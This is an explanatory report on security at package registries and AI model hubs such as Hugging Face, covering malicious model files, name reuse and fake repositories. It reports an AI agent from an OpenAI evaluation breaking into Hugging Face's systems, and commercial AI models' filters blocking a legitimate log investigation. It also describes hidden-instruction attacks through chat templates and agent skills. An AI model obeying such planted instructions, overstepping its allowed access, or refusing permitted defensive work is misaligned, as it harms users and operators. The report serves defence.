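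In commissioned audits, testers look for real flaws, often with access to the source code, rather than only checking whether a feature exists. Hex.pm, the registry for the languages Erlang and Elixir, has published a report of almost 90 pages on such an audit. The audit found that the password for publishing the core packages of Gleam, a related language, was in public source code, a problem that no maturity checklist would have revealed.

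An audit doesn't assign a level, however, and a registry can do well in an audit but still score poorly. Hex.pm offers MFA only through app codes and doesn't require anyone to use it, so it would fail level 2 for authentication. An audit also covers the code only as it was when the testers examined it. *Open Source Package Ecosystem* says that grant-funded audits of registries have been one-offs, whereas the Principles call for periodic audits.

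That survey is also the only source of numerical scores found so far, and the scores aren't very reliable. It gives npm a 3 for authentication, the same as PyPI. But npm doesn't meet two of the three requirements for that level, MFA for all maintainers and phishing-resistant MFA for critical packages, so it wouldn't earn a 3 even if a registry were allowed to miss one. Maven Central's score of 1 is justified only if a registry is allowed to miss one. The data is dated January 2025 but includes a worm from that September. The survey is published on the personal site of Michael Winser of Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that pays for much of the security work at registries. Winser knows the field well, but he isn't an independent examiner because his project funds registries' security work.

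Outsiders can check some security measures more reliably than others. Nesbitt looks at which features each registry lets users turn on, and academic studies count how publishers use them. *Open Source, Open Threats* found provenance on only 12 of npm's 100 most-downloaded packages in 2025. A year later, Santos-Grueiro found it on about half of the popular npm packages sampled, but those samples excluded packages that seldom publish, so comparing the two figures overstates the growth. Outsiders can't easily see how a registry recovers lost accounts or protects its own servers, where a failure would do the most harm.

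### Encouragement, orders and attacks

Encouragement alone has had modest results. In 2019, the company Tidelift asked the maintainers it worked with to confirm that they used MFA on their package registry. Zaharia (2019), in *The current state of two-factor authentication across package managers*, reports that 46% had said yes after two weeks, though some of the rest may not have answered. GitHub reported in April 2024 that 95% of the users it had targeted with its MFA requirement during 2023 had enrolled. The groups and years differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of making MFA mandatory, but more encouragement probably wouldn't have closed it.

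The main MFA mandates came before the Principles. npm, NuGet, PyPI and RubyGems all introduced one in 2022, and PyPI extended its rule to everyone five weeks before version 0.1 of the Principles came out. The registries seem to have influenced one another more. Infosecurity Magazine's *RubyGems Mandates MFA for Top-100 Package Maintainers* quotes RubyGems as saying that its policy would bring it "in line with" other ecosystems, meaning npm and PyPI. RubyGems also faced a surge in account takeovers.

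Attacks have also pushed registries to improve security. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* links GitHub's plan for npm to the Shai-Hulud worm, but npm had launched trusted publishing six weeks before the worm appeared. The worm therefore better explains the plan's deadlines and the end of the old tokens than the trusted publishing technology.

In June 2026, the Fedora Linux project made MFA compulsory for a privileged group of packagers who can change any package in the distribution. Existing members had three months to comply. According to OpenNET's *Проект Fedora вводит обязательную двухфакторную аутентификацию для привилегированных сопровождающих*, the project had only recommended MFA until somebody took over a developer's account and acted in that person's name. This stated reason is better evidence that an attack prompted the rule than the date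 alone would be. Fedora still only recommends MFA for ordinary packagers, so the attack changed the rule just for the people who could do the most damage.

On 22 May 2026, attackers hit laravel-lang, a set of PHP packages. Within days, Packagist announced that it would no longer let anyone change a published stable version by moving its Git tag. Packagist says it had been working through the details for a while, as part of nearly a year of security work, so the timing alone doesn't show that the attack prompted the change. The recent attacks surely added urgency, though, since moving old tags was a key step in nearly all of them.

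Registries sometimes add a security feature because a grant pays for it. Packagist had a public log because Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had paid for it before the attacks. The log recorded every tag the attackers moved, which let staff reconstruct what had happened and when.

The lack of compulsory MFA is the most visible gap in Packagist's defences, but requiring it might have done little against these attacks. The attackers used stolen GitHub accounts and access tokens, so they never had to log in to Packagist. Fixed versions and the planned approval step are better protection against such attacks. Packagist still wants everyone to use MFA and intends to show on each maintainer's profile whether they do.

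That revives the dispute from the drafting of the Principles over whether such profiles help attackers. Packagist argues that attackers already choose targets by download counts, and that MFA status affects only how feasible an attack is. But feasibility matters, because an attacker with 20 equally popular targets will start with the easiest. Packagist's stronger arguments are that users currently can't see the risk at all, and that publicity will get MFA adopted faster than private reminders have. Packagist has offered MFA since 2019, so reminders have had enough time to work.

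### Small teams and donated servers

*Open Source Package Ecosystem* puts the staff at five each for PyPI and Maven Central, three each for RubyGems and crates.io, and ten for npm. Volunteers also help run some registries. In *Package registry economics*, a talk at the FOSDEM conference in 2026, Winser described a team of seven in which Alpha-Omega funded two people and the other five were volunteers.

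The servers are mostly donated. The same survey values the network capacity that Fastly donates to PyPI at $1.8 million a month, or nearly $22 million a year. That may be too high, since a customer that size would negotiate a discount, but even a fifth of it would take nearly all of the Python Software Foundation's 2023 revenue of $4.4 million.

Smaller gifts also matter. PyPI (2026) says it would face an emergency migration or a bill of tens of thousands of dollars a month if a sponsor such as Amazon's cloud business didn't renew. Either would take money and time from its other work. Amazon has renewed every year since 2018, and PyPI values that predictability as much as the amount. PyPI also asks users to cache their downloads, which it says usually takes about six lines of configuration.

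Registries need people to review malware reports and recover accounts, even when their servers are donated. According to Slashdot's *Open Source Registries Don't Have Enough Money To Implement Basic Security*, Winser estimated that running a registry the size of crates.io could cost $5 million to $8 million a year, on top of donated bandwidth and infrastructure. The Rust Foundation's total budget for 2024 was about $1.9 million.

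Grants fill part of the gap. Alpha-Omega has paid for security staff, development and audits at registries since 2022. Between 2023 and 2025, it gave about $1.3 million to the Python Software Foundation, $950,000 to Ruby Central, which runs RubyGems, and $911,000 to the Rust Foundation. OpenSSF reports that a group including Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI has committed $12.5 million through Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, though this is for open source security in general. A registry can't easily hire a malware analyst on a grant that may end next year, and Alpha-Omega wants the registries to become financially self-sustaining.

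The registries first said this jointly in September 2025, in the open letter *Open infrastructure is not free* (Eclipse Foundation, 2025). In May 2026, they formed the Sustaining Package Registries Working Group under the Linux Foundation. The group aims to develop funding models, share information about threats, write common policies and terms, and explain the costs to users, according to Sonatype (2026), a founding member that runs Maven Central. A second letter the same month called for commercial users to become paying customers.

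Four months later, the companies on OpenSSF's governing board replied that they intend to take part "as enterprise customers", in OpenSSF's words. The signatories include GitHub, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The pledge names no sum or date, so it would be hard for a company to break. ITPro notes that it also doesn't commit any registry to particular prices or tiers.

### Should companies pay for downloads?

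The case for charging rests on who uses the service. *Open Source Package Ecosystem* reports that 1% of internet addresses take 83% of Maven Central's bandwidth. dri.es' *Open Source infrastructure deserves a business model* argues for tying the cost to the organisations that rely on the infrastructure most. Winser argues, more practically, that if a company pays for a registry as a normal operating cost, the money no longer has to come from its open source donations budget, which is smaller and easier to cut.

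Sonatype's *Open is not costless* warns that if nobody makes the costs explicit, scarcity will determine the decisions. Sonatype sells tools for managing open source packages, so it isn't neutral, but the non-profit registries signed the same letters.

In their May letter, OpenSSF and the registries call a fee per download tempting but don't propose one. Such a fee would reward companies for caching, which PyPI wants anyway. But revenue would fall as companies cached more, while the cost of checking identities and handling malware stayed the same. The fee would also be hard to collect, because when Tom installs tidewise from home, the registry can't tell whether he is working on his employer's ferry timetable or on a hobby.

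Selling subscriptions to extra services avoids that problem. The pledge mentions support channels, private connections for heavy users and analytics on how people publish and use packages. Packagist already gets most of its funding from a paid service for private packages, and in May it announced a sponsorship scheme starting at €2,500 a month. By the survey's estimate, a security specialist costs $150,000 to $250,000 a year, so it would take at least five sponsors at that rate to pay for one.

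Security itself could become a paid extra. The pledge lists malware scanning, quarantine and guaranteed response times among the things funded registries could deliver. OpenSSF says that these would benefit everyone and that individuals and small organisations will keep free access. That promise is easy to keep for scanning, which protects all users once a registry does it, but response times can differ by customer. Packagist has so far divided free and paid services sensibly, publishing malware warnings to everyone and selling companies a way to enforce their own rules across all their projects.

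Charging could also cause legal problems in Europe, because the Cyber Resilience Act's exemption for hosting packages doesn't cover commercial supply. A registry that sold support contracts could probably still argue that the packages were free, but this argument would be weaker for a registry that sold access to them. That registry might have a distributor's duties for millions of files. The working group should address this in its plan for standard terms before anyone signs a contract.

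The money would also go to registries with rich users. Hackage, the Haskell package registry, has no MFA. Nesbitt found a request for it that had been open since November 2023, with a volunteer ready to do the work. Hackage is unlikely to have many enterprise customers, so it would still need grants or a share of what the larger registries earn.

A registry's funding does not determine whether it requires MFA. GitHub and its owner Microsoft cover npm's costs, and Sonatype pays for Maven Central, yet neither registry requires MFA from all its maintainers. PyPI does, with about five staff and donated servers. Funding can cover the support work that a mandate creates, but someone still has to decide to impose the mandate and tolerate the complaints. Paying customers could encourage that decision by requiring a maturity level in their contracts.

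## How the registry baseline fits model hubs

A company that wanted to put a maturity level in its contract with Hugging Face would first have to decide whether the levels apply to a model hub. A hub meets Cable and Steindler's definition of a package repository if a model counts as a package. It also has user accounts and accepts finished files, so all four tracks would apply. But the Principles never mention models, and CISA announced them as voluntary levels for package repositories.

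No security agency or standards body appears to have issued a baseline for model hubs. The joint guidance on AI supply chains is the closest in subject, but it is written for organisations that download models. For now, a hub that wants an external baseline has to use the one for package registries.

### Hugging Face against the requirements

The table compares Hugging Face against 21 of the 32 requirements, based mostly on Hugging Face's own documentation. "Absent" means that its security documentation doesn't describe such a measure. The table leaves out the requirements on dependencies and command-line tools, along with five account protections that are hard to check from outside, such as limits on password guessing.

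| Requirement (level) | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written account recovery policy (1) | Met | Recovery codes, then help from support staff |
| MFA with app codes (1) | Met | Available to every user |
| Support for phishing-resistant MFA (2) | Met | Passkeys and security keys since October 2026 |
| Login without a password (3) | Met | The same passkeys |
| Compulsory MFA for critical packages (2) | Absent | No rule for popular models |
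| Compulsory MFA for all maintainers (3) | Absent | Users decide for themselves |
| Compulsory phishing-resistant MFA for critical packages (3) | Absent | No rule for popular models |
| Tokens limited to particular packages (1) | Met | Fine-grained tokens |
| Recognisable token prefix (1) | Met | Tokens begin with hf_ |
| Separate roles for managing users and publishing (2) | Met | Roles within organisations |
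| Trusted publishing (3) | Met | Since June 2026 |
| Outside scanning for leaked tokens, with automatic revocation (3) | Partly met | Scans its own repositories; no automatic revocation described |
| Build provenance (3) | Absent | Signed commits only |
| Steps against typosquatting (1) | Met | Every model name includes its owner's name |
| No replacing or reusing of versions (2) | Partly met | Commits are fixed, but branches move |
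| Disclosure policy with legal protection (1) | Partly met | A security contact; no legal protection described |
| Reporting by website, client and API (2) | Partly met | Acts on complaints; no reporting through the client described |
| Malware detection (2) | Met | Scans every file at each commit |
| Machine-readable advisories (3) | Absent | Warnings on the repository's page only |
| Periodic security reviews (3) | Met | SOC 2 Type 2 certification |
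| Public event log (3) | Partly met | Public commit histories; audit logs for paying organisations |

Hugging Face meets 11 of the 21, partly meets five and lacks five. Three of the five gaps concern compulsory MFA.

Until recently, Hugging Face didn't offer phishing-resistant MFA either. Its *Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)* described only one-time codes in September 2025. Its *Changelog* now lists passkeys and security keys, both for signing in and as a second factor. Releasebot's *Hugging Face Release Notes* (2026) dates the change to 21 October 2026.

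An organisation can require its members to use MFA only if it has a paid plan, according to Hugging Face's *Advanced Security*. This is an odd thing to charge for, because the people who download a popular model bear most of the risk from a weak login. If five volunteers publish such a model together without a paid plan, four of them can't make the fifth use MFA. Hugging Face could require MFA for the top 1% of models by downloads, as Cable and Steindler suggest for packages. That would cover about 30,000 repositories, which account for most of the hub's downloads.

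The recovery policy passes because level 1 requires only that it exist in writing. Hugging Face tells users who have lost both their password and their second factor to contact support, who will ask for other proof of identity, such as an SSH key or a personal access token. But attackers tend to steal tokens, so someone who found Ines's token in a build log might be able to use it to convince support that they are Ines.

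Hugging Face's token controls compare well with those of the package registries. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* describes fine-grained tokens, which can limit a program to particular repositories. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* announced trusted publishing from GitHub, GitLab and custom build systems in June 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers*, the token issued through trusted publishing works for one repository and lasts an hour. npm's token expires within minutes, but npm supports only three build services. A company with its own build system may therefore be able to use trusted publishing for its models before it can for its npm packages.

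Trusted publishing is also optional on Hugging Face, and an ordinary access token stays valid until someone revokes it. npm now limits its publishing tokens to 90 days. The Principles set no maximum lifetime for tokens, so the lack of a limit doesn't count against Hugging Face.

Hugging Face also scans every new or changed file for passwords and tokens that people uploaded by accident, but this scan finds only leaks on the hub itself.

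Build provenance is harder to carry over to models. A package's build usually takes minutes on a public build service, and anyone can read the source code. Training a model can take weeks on a company's private machines, with data the company won't release. Hugging Face could record which workflow uploaded a model, as PyPI does for packages, but users would still learn little about how the weights were produced. A baseline for hubs would have to list the facts about training that a publisher should sign.

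On the strict reading, Hugging Face would reach level 2 for authorization. It would score 0 for general capabilities, despite its malware scans and audits, if it doesn't promise anywhere to legally protect researchers who report flaws. Stowage's authentication score fell to 0 in the same way, because of a page of text.

### Three other hubs

Kaggle has accounts and accepts uploads, so most of the requirements apply to it too. Going by its documentation, it is ahead of Hugging Face on signing models and behind on scanning them. It has become more important since 2023, when TensorFlow Hub moved all its models there, as Digregorio and colleagues note.

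PyTorch Hub is more like Go's module proxy. Most of the requirements on logins, tokens and versions don't apply to it, and security depends on GitHub, which hosts the models. GitHub offers some protection, since it already requires MFA from many of the people who contribute code there. The PyTorch team keeps an official list of models, and publishers apply to join it by proposing a change that the team can review. But the loading command takes the name of a GitHub repository, so people can load models that aren't on the list.

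Like Hugging Face, the Chinese hub ModelScope lets people upload repositories under their own accounts. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) treats both as platforms where loading a model can run the publisher's code. The same requirements should therefore apply to ModelScope. Attackers have already used both hubs in one campaign.

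### What pinning a commit fixes

A model repository often has no fixed releases like those on npm. Its default branch, main, is a label that moves to the newest commit, so a program that requests inesk/harbour-surge without specifying a revision gets whichever commit main points to at that moment.

Tom can instead request a specific commit. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, he does this by setting `revision` to the commit's ID. Git computes the ID from the files and their history, so a commit with different files has a different ID. For example, Tom might test the model at a commit whose ID begins with 3f9a.

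| What happens next | Program that asks for main | Program pinned to 3f9a |
|---|---|---|
| Ines uploads retrained weights | Gets weights Tom hasn't tested | Gets the weights Tom tested |
| A thief uses Ines's token to add malicious code | Gets the malicious code | Gets the original files |
| Ines deletes her account | Fails | Fails |
| A stranger registers inesk and recreates the model | Gets the stranger's files | Fails, because the new repository has no such commit |

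The last row is the best argument for pinning, because a failed download is a nuisance but Tom finds out about it. He may also welcome the result in the first row, since a retrained model can give different forecasts even if Ines is honest.

A pin only works if it names an exact commit. If Tom puts a branch name in the revision setting, the files he loads can change again. Some models also fetch their Python code from a second repository, which the pin on the first doesn't cover. Transformers has a separate setting for that, code_revision. Releasebot lists a fix from October 2026 that passes this setting to every pipeline loader, so some loaders may have ignored it before. Hugging Face also offers storage buckets, which it recommends for data that doesn't need version control. Owners can overwrite the files in a bucket, and there are no commits to pin.

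Hugging Face's own developers seem to have had to deal with both changing and disappearing files. Their October release notes for Transformers list one change that pins a shared dataset and another that skips some tests because the model checkpoint they need is gone.

A hub therefore satisfies the Principles' level 1 requirement that users can pin, but only partly satisfies the level 2 rule against replacing published versions. It would pass in full if each commit counted as a version, but hardly anyone chooses a commit. npm's client automatically writes exact versions into a lockfile, whereas Tom has to find the commit ID and type it into his code. A loading library could fix much of this by recording the commit on first use and asking the user before moving to another.

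### Models descended from other models

If tidewise uses another package, that package stays separate, and Tom can upgrade it when someone finds a flaw. Models don't usually combine like this. A developer who adapts harbour-surge to the Baltic changes Ines's weights and publishes the result as a new model. If the original turns out to be poisoned, a corrected version from Ines doesn't fix the Baltic model, and its developer has to start again.

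The requirement to warn users about vulnerable dependencies could still be useful on a hub if it covered a model's ancestors. Hugging Face already has some of the data for this. Its Models page can list every adapter or compressed version on the hub, and since May 2026 it can also hide all derived models, according to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026). A warning on a poisoned model could therefore also appear on its known descendants, though a publisher could avoid the warning by not disclosing where a model came from.

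### When a stranger takes over an old name

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, September 2025) describes two ways to exploit an abandoned name on Hugging Face. In the simpler one, programs that load inesk/harbour-surge fail when Ines deletes her account, then work again when a stranger recreates the model under the same name.

In the other, Ines first transfers the model to her new employer, which publishes it as portlab/harbour-surge. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so Tom's program keeps working and he has no reason to change it. Then Ines deletes her old account. When a stranger registers inesk and creates a model with the old name, the redirect stops and Tom's program downloads the stranger's model without showing an error. The redirect is a sensible feature, but it makes this attack harder to notice.

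The problem spread beyond Hugging Face because other companies list its models in their own catalogues. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry let customers run Hugging Face models on their clouds. Saraf and Balassiano found models in both catalogues whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each catalogue, they registered one of the abandoned account names, uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them, and deployed it as a customer would.

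Both attempts gave the researchers access to the environment that ran the model. On Google's cloud, this was a container with limited reach. On Microsoft's, they got the same permissions as the deployed model's endpoint, which they describe as a first foothold in the customer's Azure environment. They removed the malicious code afterwards, and they don't report that any criminals had used the same attack.

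Google's catalogue showed a green tick beside models that Google had verified. The tick meant that a model would run on Vertex AI, but a customer could easily think it meant that Google vouched for the publisher.

Saraf and Balassiano also searched GitHub and found thousands of open source projects, some of them well known, that referred to models with reusable names. Kaggle offers thousands of models from Hugging Face, and several of those were vulnerable too. So Tom could have received a stranger's model without visiting Hugging Face.

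Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models without an owner and blocks their deployment. This helps, but a stranger might register a name within hours of its release, and the model would then have an owner again by the time of the next scan. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano still considered the underlying problem unsolved. They advise users to pin commits, keep their own copies of important models and search their code for model names, including in default settings and comments.

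The baseline probably wouldn't have prevented this. Its level 2 rule on deleted versions doesn't protect a project's name on registries or hubs, and more programs download the newest files by name alone from hubs than from registries.

Hugging Face could retire the names of popular repositories, as GitHub does. At the least, it could refuse to release a name while it is still redirecting requests for that name, since those requests show that people depend on it. Abandoned names would pile up, and an honest newcomer would occasionally have to choose another one, but these drawbacks seem minor.

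### Popularity as a disguise

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds personal information in text and blanks it out. Its address on Hugging Face is openai/privacy-filter. Soon afterwards, someone published Open-OSS/privacy-filter, with a description copied almost word for word from OpenAI's.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the copy included instructions to download the repository and run a setup script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and other private files. The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it.

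There were probably fewer than 244,000 victims. The Hacker News reports a suspicion that the attackers inflated the numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. A program can download a file thousands of times, and anyone with enough accounts can add likes. Even if most of the downloads were fake, they helped the attackers reach real people by moving the model to the top of the trending list.

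Hugging Face passes the typosquatting requirement because it has namespaces, but these only stop a stranger from publishing under an existing owner's name, such as openai. They also let every account publish its own privacy-filter, whereas the stranger on npm had to use a misspelled name, tidewize. A user can tell openai/privacy-filter from Open-OSS/privacy-filter only by knowing which owner to expect, and Open-OSS sounds plausible for a model with open weights.

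A verified badge could help with that. Hugging Face gives one to organisations that have proved they control a web domain. According to its documentation, the badge appears on the organisation's page, so someone who goes straight to a model from the trending list may not see it.

The Principles don't cover rankings or popularity counts. They use downloads only to decide which packages are critical, so an attacker who faked enough downloads would only be required to turn on MFA. Under a baseline for hubs, platforms should probably take more care over what they promote. For example, a hub could keep repositories from new accounts off its trending list for a few days, much as a cooldown keeps new releases out of a project. This would mean less attention for some honest newcomers in their first week.

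Pinning wouldn't have helped much against the fake Privacy Filter, because anyone who pinned it would have pinned the malicious script. The script also fetched its next command from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change what it did without making a new commit.

HiddenLayer, the security company that reported the fake, found six more repositories with a similar script. It also traced some of the infrastructure to a campaign that had used a malicious npm package called trevlo, and thinks the two campaigns are possibly linked. If they are, a registry and a hub that shared their lists of malicious domains might each have caught the other's attacker.

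### The counterfeit Qwen2 models

A second campaign tested the requirements on malware and reporting. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models. The campaign began in September 2026 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards, which are also good for mining cryptocurrency.

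The most popular one, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, nearly nine-tenths of the campaign's total. It contained no model. If the user allowed the repository's Python code to run, a script installed a mining program, disguised it as part of the operating system and removed any rival miners it found. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

Hugging Face's scanners had checked these files and found nothing wrong. They looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but the files contained ordinary Python code that did something harmful. Hugging Face would still pass the malware requirement, since scanning for known malware is enough to satisfy it.

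Detection doesn't necessarily stop a download either. When a scan finds an infected file, Hugging Face displays a warning and advises the owner to remove it, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. An owner who uploaded the file on purpose won't take that advice, and a program that loads the model by name may never show anyone the warning.

In response to complaints, Hugging Face and ModelScope both removed accounts linked to the first wave, which researchers had found through backup files the attacker left in a test account. A few days later, another 19 repositories appeared. When Antipov's article came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main fake, but a copy under another account was still available. If the files were identical, Hugging Face could have found the copy at once by comparing its file hashes with those of the blocked repository.

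Pluto Security warns that downloads don't equal infected servers. There were probably far fewer infected servers than downloads, since Pluto estimates that the attacker's main wallet received only about $5,000. That is a poor return for a month or two of work, but hub accounts are free, so it can still be worthwhile to come back after each removal.

### A registry for agents' skills

ClawHub distributes skills, which are instructions, sometimes with code, for an AI agent to do a particular job. It opened with few of the controls in the table above, even though an agent may have access to its user's files and passwords while following a skill.

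ClawHub has since added security checks, and by June 2026 each skill's page could show the results. The *Huggingface Hub* page, for a skill that manages files on Hugging Face, says the skill works as advertised but users should be careful with tokens and uploads. It recommends a token with as few permissions as possible.

One of the checks, made by NVIDIA, looks for hidden instructions as well as for code that sends data elsewhere. The Principles have no equivalent, so a new registry could reach level 3 on every track without any defence against hidden instructions. An agent might read a skill's description and act on it, which npm's client doesn't do with a package's description, so plain text in a skill can be as dangerous as a script.

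### The July 2026 intrusion

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. Schneier (2026) later reported in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the intruder was an AI agent running an internal OpenAI evaluation.

The failure was in the system that processes datasets. Hugging Face hosts datasets as well as models, and its servers open the datasets automatically. An attacker used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in that process and run code on one of the hub's own machines.

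The intrusion exposed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. When the company disclosed the intrusion, it was still checking whether partner or customer data was involved. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps, and its published software was clean.

Hugging Face closed both flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. The intrusion happened over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that serious ones now reach staff within minutes on any day. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

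During its investigation, Hugging Face first tried to analyze more than 17,000 logged events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It used an open-weight model on its own machines instead, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready.

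None of the 32 requirements directly covers any of these repairs. The closest is the periodic review at level 3, which Hugging Face arguably met. It has SOC 2 Type 2 certification, which it also listed in 2024. For this certification, an outside auditor examines whether a company's security controls worked over a period of time. Such an audit can confirm that a company follows its own procedures without finding a flaw in the code that opens datasets.

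This gap matters more for a hub than for a package registry. npm mainly stores and distributes archives. Hugging Face also previews datasets, runs apps that users have uploaded and rents out computers for users' jobs, so its own servers constantly handle strangers' files. A baseline for hubs should require them to isolate the machines that open uploads, deny those machines access to valuable credentials, and have someone on call at weekends.

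The Principles also do not specify when a platform must tell its users about an intrusion. Hugging Face deserves credit for telling its users within days and in some detail.

If the intruder had changed public models, pinning a commit might not have protected Tom. His program relies on the hub to send that commit's files, and an intruder with enough control could send others. He would be safer with his own copy of the model, or at least a list of the files' hashes made before the intrusion.

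## Model files that run code when loaded

Even if a hub sends Tom exactly the files that Ines uploaded, loading them can run code on his machine. A safer format for the weights removes only part of this danger, because a model repository contains other files that can also run code.

### Why a pickle can run code

A running program holds a model in memory as Python objects. To save the model, the program converts these objects into a sequence of bytes, which is called serialization. Pickle is Python's built-in serialization method, and PyTorch uses it for its model files.

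A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and the loader follows them in order. Some instructions supply a number or text, some look up a Python function or class by name, and others call whatever the loader has just looked up. This lets pickle save almost any object, including types that its designers never thought of. But it also lets whoever writes the file choose which functions the loader calls, including ones unrelated to models.

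*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) shows the instructions from a harmless model file beside those from a malicious one. The harmless file's instructions look up the class that defines the model and build the model. The malicious file's instructions first run a command to delete every file on the computer, then continue with the instructions for the model. If the command were less destructive, a user who loaded the file would get a working model and might never notice that anything else had happened.

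PyTorch now limits the code that model files can run when loaded with a setting called `weights_only`, which makes the loader accept only tensors (tables of numbers) and a few simple types. The setting has been on by default since version 2.6, but users lose this default protection if they use an older version or copy a script that turns it off.

### Inside a safetensors file

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 to prevent weights files from running code when loaded. A safetensors file has three parts. For example, a tiny version of harbour-surge might have a single tensor called surge, with two rows and three columns of four-byte numbers.

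| Part | Size in bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Header length | 8 | The number 61 |
| Header | 61 | The tensor's name, number type, shape and position |
| Numbers | 24 | The six numbers, one after another |

The loader reads the header's length, 61 bytes, from the first eight bytes of the file. It then reads the header, which is written in JSON, a common text format for data, and describes the last 24 bytes as a two-by-three table. The loader copies the table's numbers into memory. It never looks up or calls a function from the file, so an attacker has no instruction to tamper with.

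This file must be exactly 93 bytes long. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the loader rejects a file unless its tensors fill it exactly, so nobody can hide a program after the last number. The loader could still contain an ordinary programming error, but the format gives an attacker far fewer opportunities than pickle does.

There doesn't seem to be a reliable current figure for the share of models that use safetensors. Published shares can differ widely because they count different things. For example, a hub might have ten repositories: four with only safetensors, two with both safetensors and pickle, three with only pickle, and one with no weights. Safetensors would be in 60% of all repositories and 67% of those with weights, but only 40% of all repositories would have safetensors and no pickle. If the popular models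 all use safetensors, the format could account for more than 90% of downloads.

Casey and colleagues started from 996,939 Hugging Face repositories in August 2024 and studied 1,032 that were created before safetensors came out and changed again in 2024. This is a good way to find out who switches, and they found that adoption was growing. But the sample leaves out every newer model, many of which presumably never used pickle. The most useful figure for safety would be how often programs load the safetensors file, because a repository with both formats protects users only if their programs load that file instead of the pickle one.

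### What a safe weights file leaves open

Tom's software still needs the model's structure, which a safetensors file leaves out. The Transformers library includes code for many kinds of model, and the configuration file specifies which to use. For an unusual structure, the configuration file points to Python files that Ines has added to the repository.

Transformers is meant to refuse these files unless Tom sets `trust_remote_code` to true, much as npm 12 skips install scripts that nobody has approved. If he sets it, Ines's code runs with the same access to files and passwords as his own programs, whatever format the weights are in. The counterfeit Qwen2 models worked this way.

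Configuration files can be dangerous even without Python files beside them. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) warned that attackers could use configuration files to run code and that researchers had largely overlooked the problem. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes a later example, a flaw in the Transformers library. According to TechRepublic's *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, it affected people who had installed an optional package common on machines with graphics cards. Affected versions had about 232 million downloads before the fix, though far fewer machines would have had the optional package.

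Language models also come with a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. Someone can change the template to add instructions that the user never sees. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* reports tests of templates with hidden instructions on 18 open models, including an attack that made models give plausible but wrong answers.

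Criminals have begun to do this too. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned 3.27 million Hugging Face repositories and found five malicious models in GGUF, a popular format for running language models on personal computers. In two of them, the end of the file hid a Windows program that gave the attacker remote access when run. It did nothing at first, but the publisher later changed the chat templates so that the models prompted users to run a command that would start it. In the other three, a trigger phrase made the template add an instruction for a coding agent to download and run a script.

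A safetensors file could not hold the hidden program, but models in that format keep the chat template in a separate file, which carries the same risk. Hugging Face had removed the five models by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads, according to 黃 (2026) in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*. Anyone who had pinned an earlier commit of the first two models would still have had the hidden program, but not the request to run it.

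### Flaws in formats that promised safety

Some formats save the whole model, including its structure, so that a user can restore it with one command. The Keras framework uses an archive with a JSON configuration file. Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, uses a similar format for scikit-learn models. Both formats avoid pickle and are advertised as secure.

Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano compared how five frameworks and five hubs handle shared models. They then examined the code of Keras and Skops by hand and found six new vulnerabilities, three in each. All six let a malicious model run arbitrary code while loading.

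Keras has a safe mode, on by default, which blocks layers containing the publisher's own Python code. But a model's configuration file could still name ordinary Python functions from outside Keras, and Keras would call them. In version 3.9, the developers allowed only functions from a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. Researchers then found a way to switch off safe mode using Keras's own functions, and the developers tightened the rules again.

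The third Keras flaw was simpler. When a user asked for safe mode while loading a model in Keras's older format, Keras silently ignored the request. Google's security team declined to treat this as a flaw to fix because it no longer considered safe mode a reliable security boundary. The Keras team fixed it anyway in version 3.11.3.

Users must approve any unfamiliar types in a model before Skops loads them. In two of the flaws, Skops checked types that differed from the code it ran, so even a careful user could have approved an attack. In the third, a tool for writing a model's documentation could silently fall back on a pickle-based loader. The Skops developers have fixed all three.

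Replacing pickle with JSON was not enough because these libraries turn the JSON text into function calls. ONNX, another full-model format, is harder to abuse because a model can use only a limited set of mathematical operations. It is also less flexible, since it can't represent many scikit-learn models and is a poor choice for further training.

The researchers also surveyed 62 people without telling them the study was about security, and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Participants saw short loading scripts with a protective setting on or off and rated their comfort from 1 to 10.

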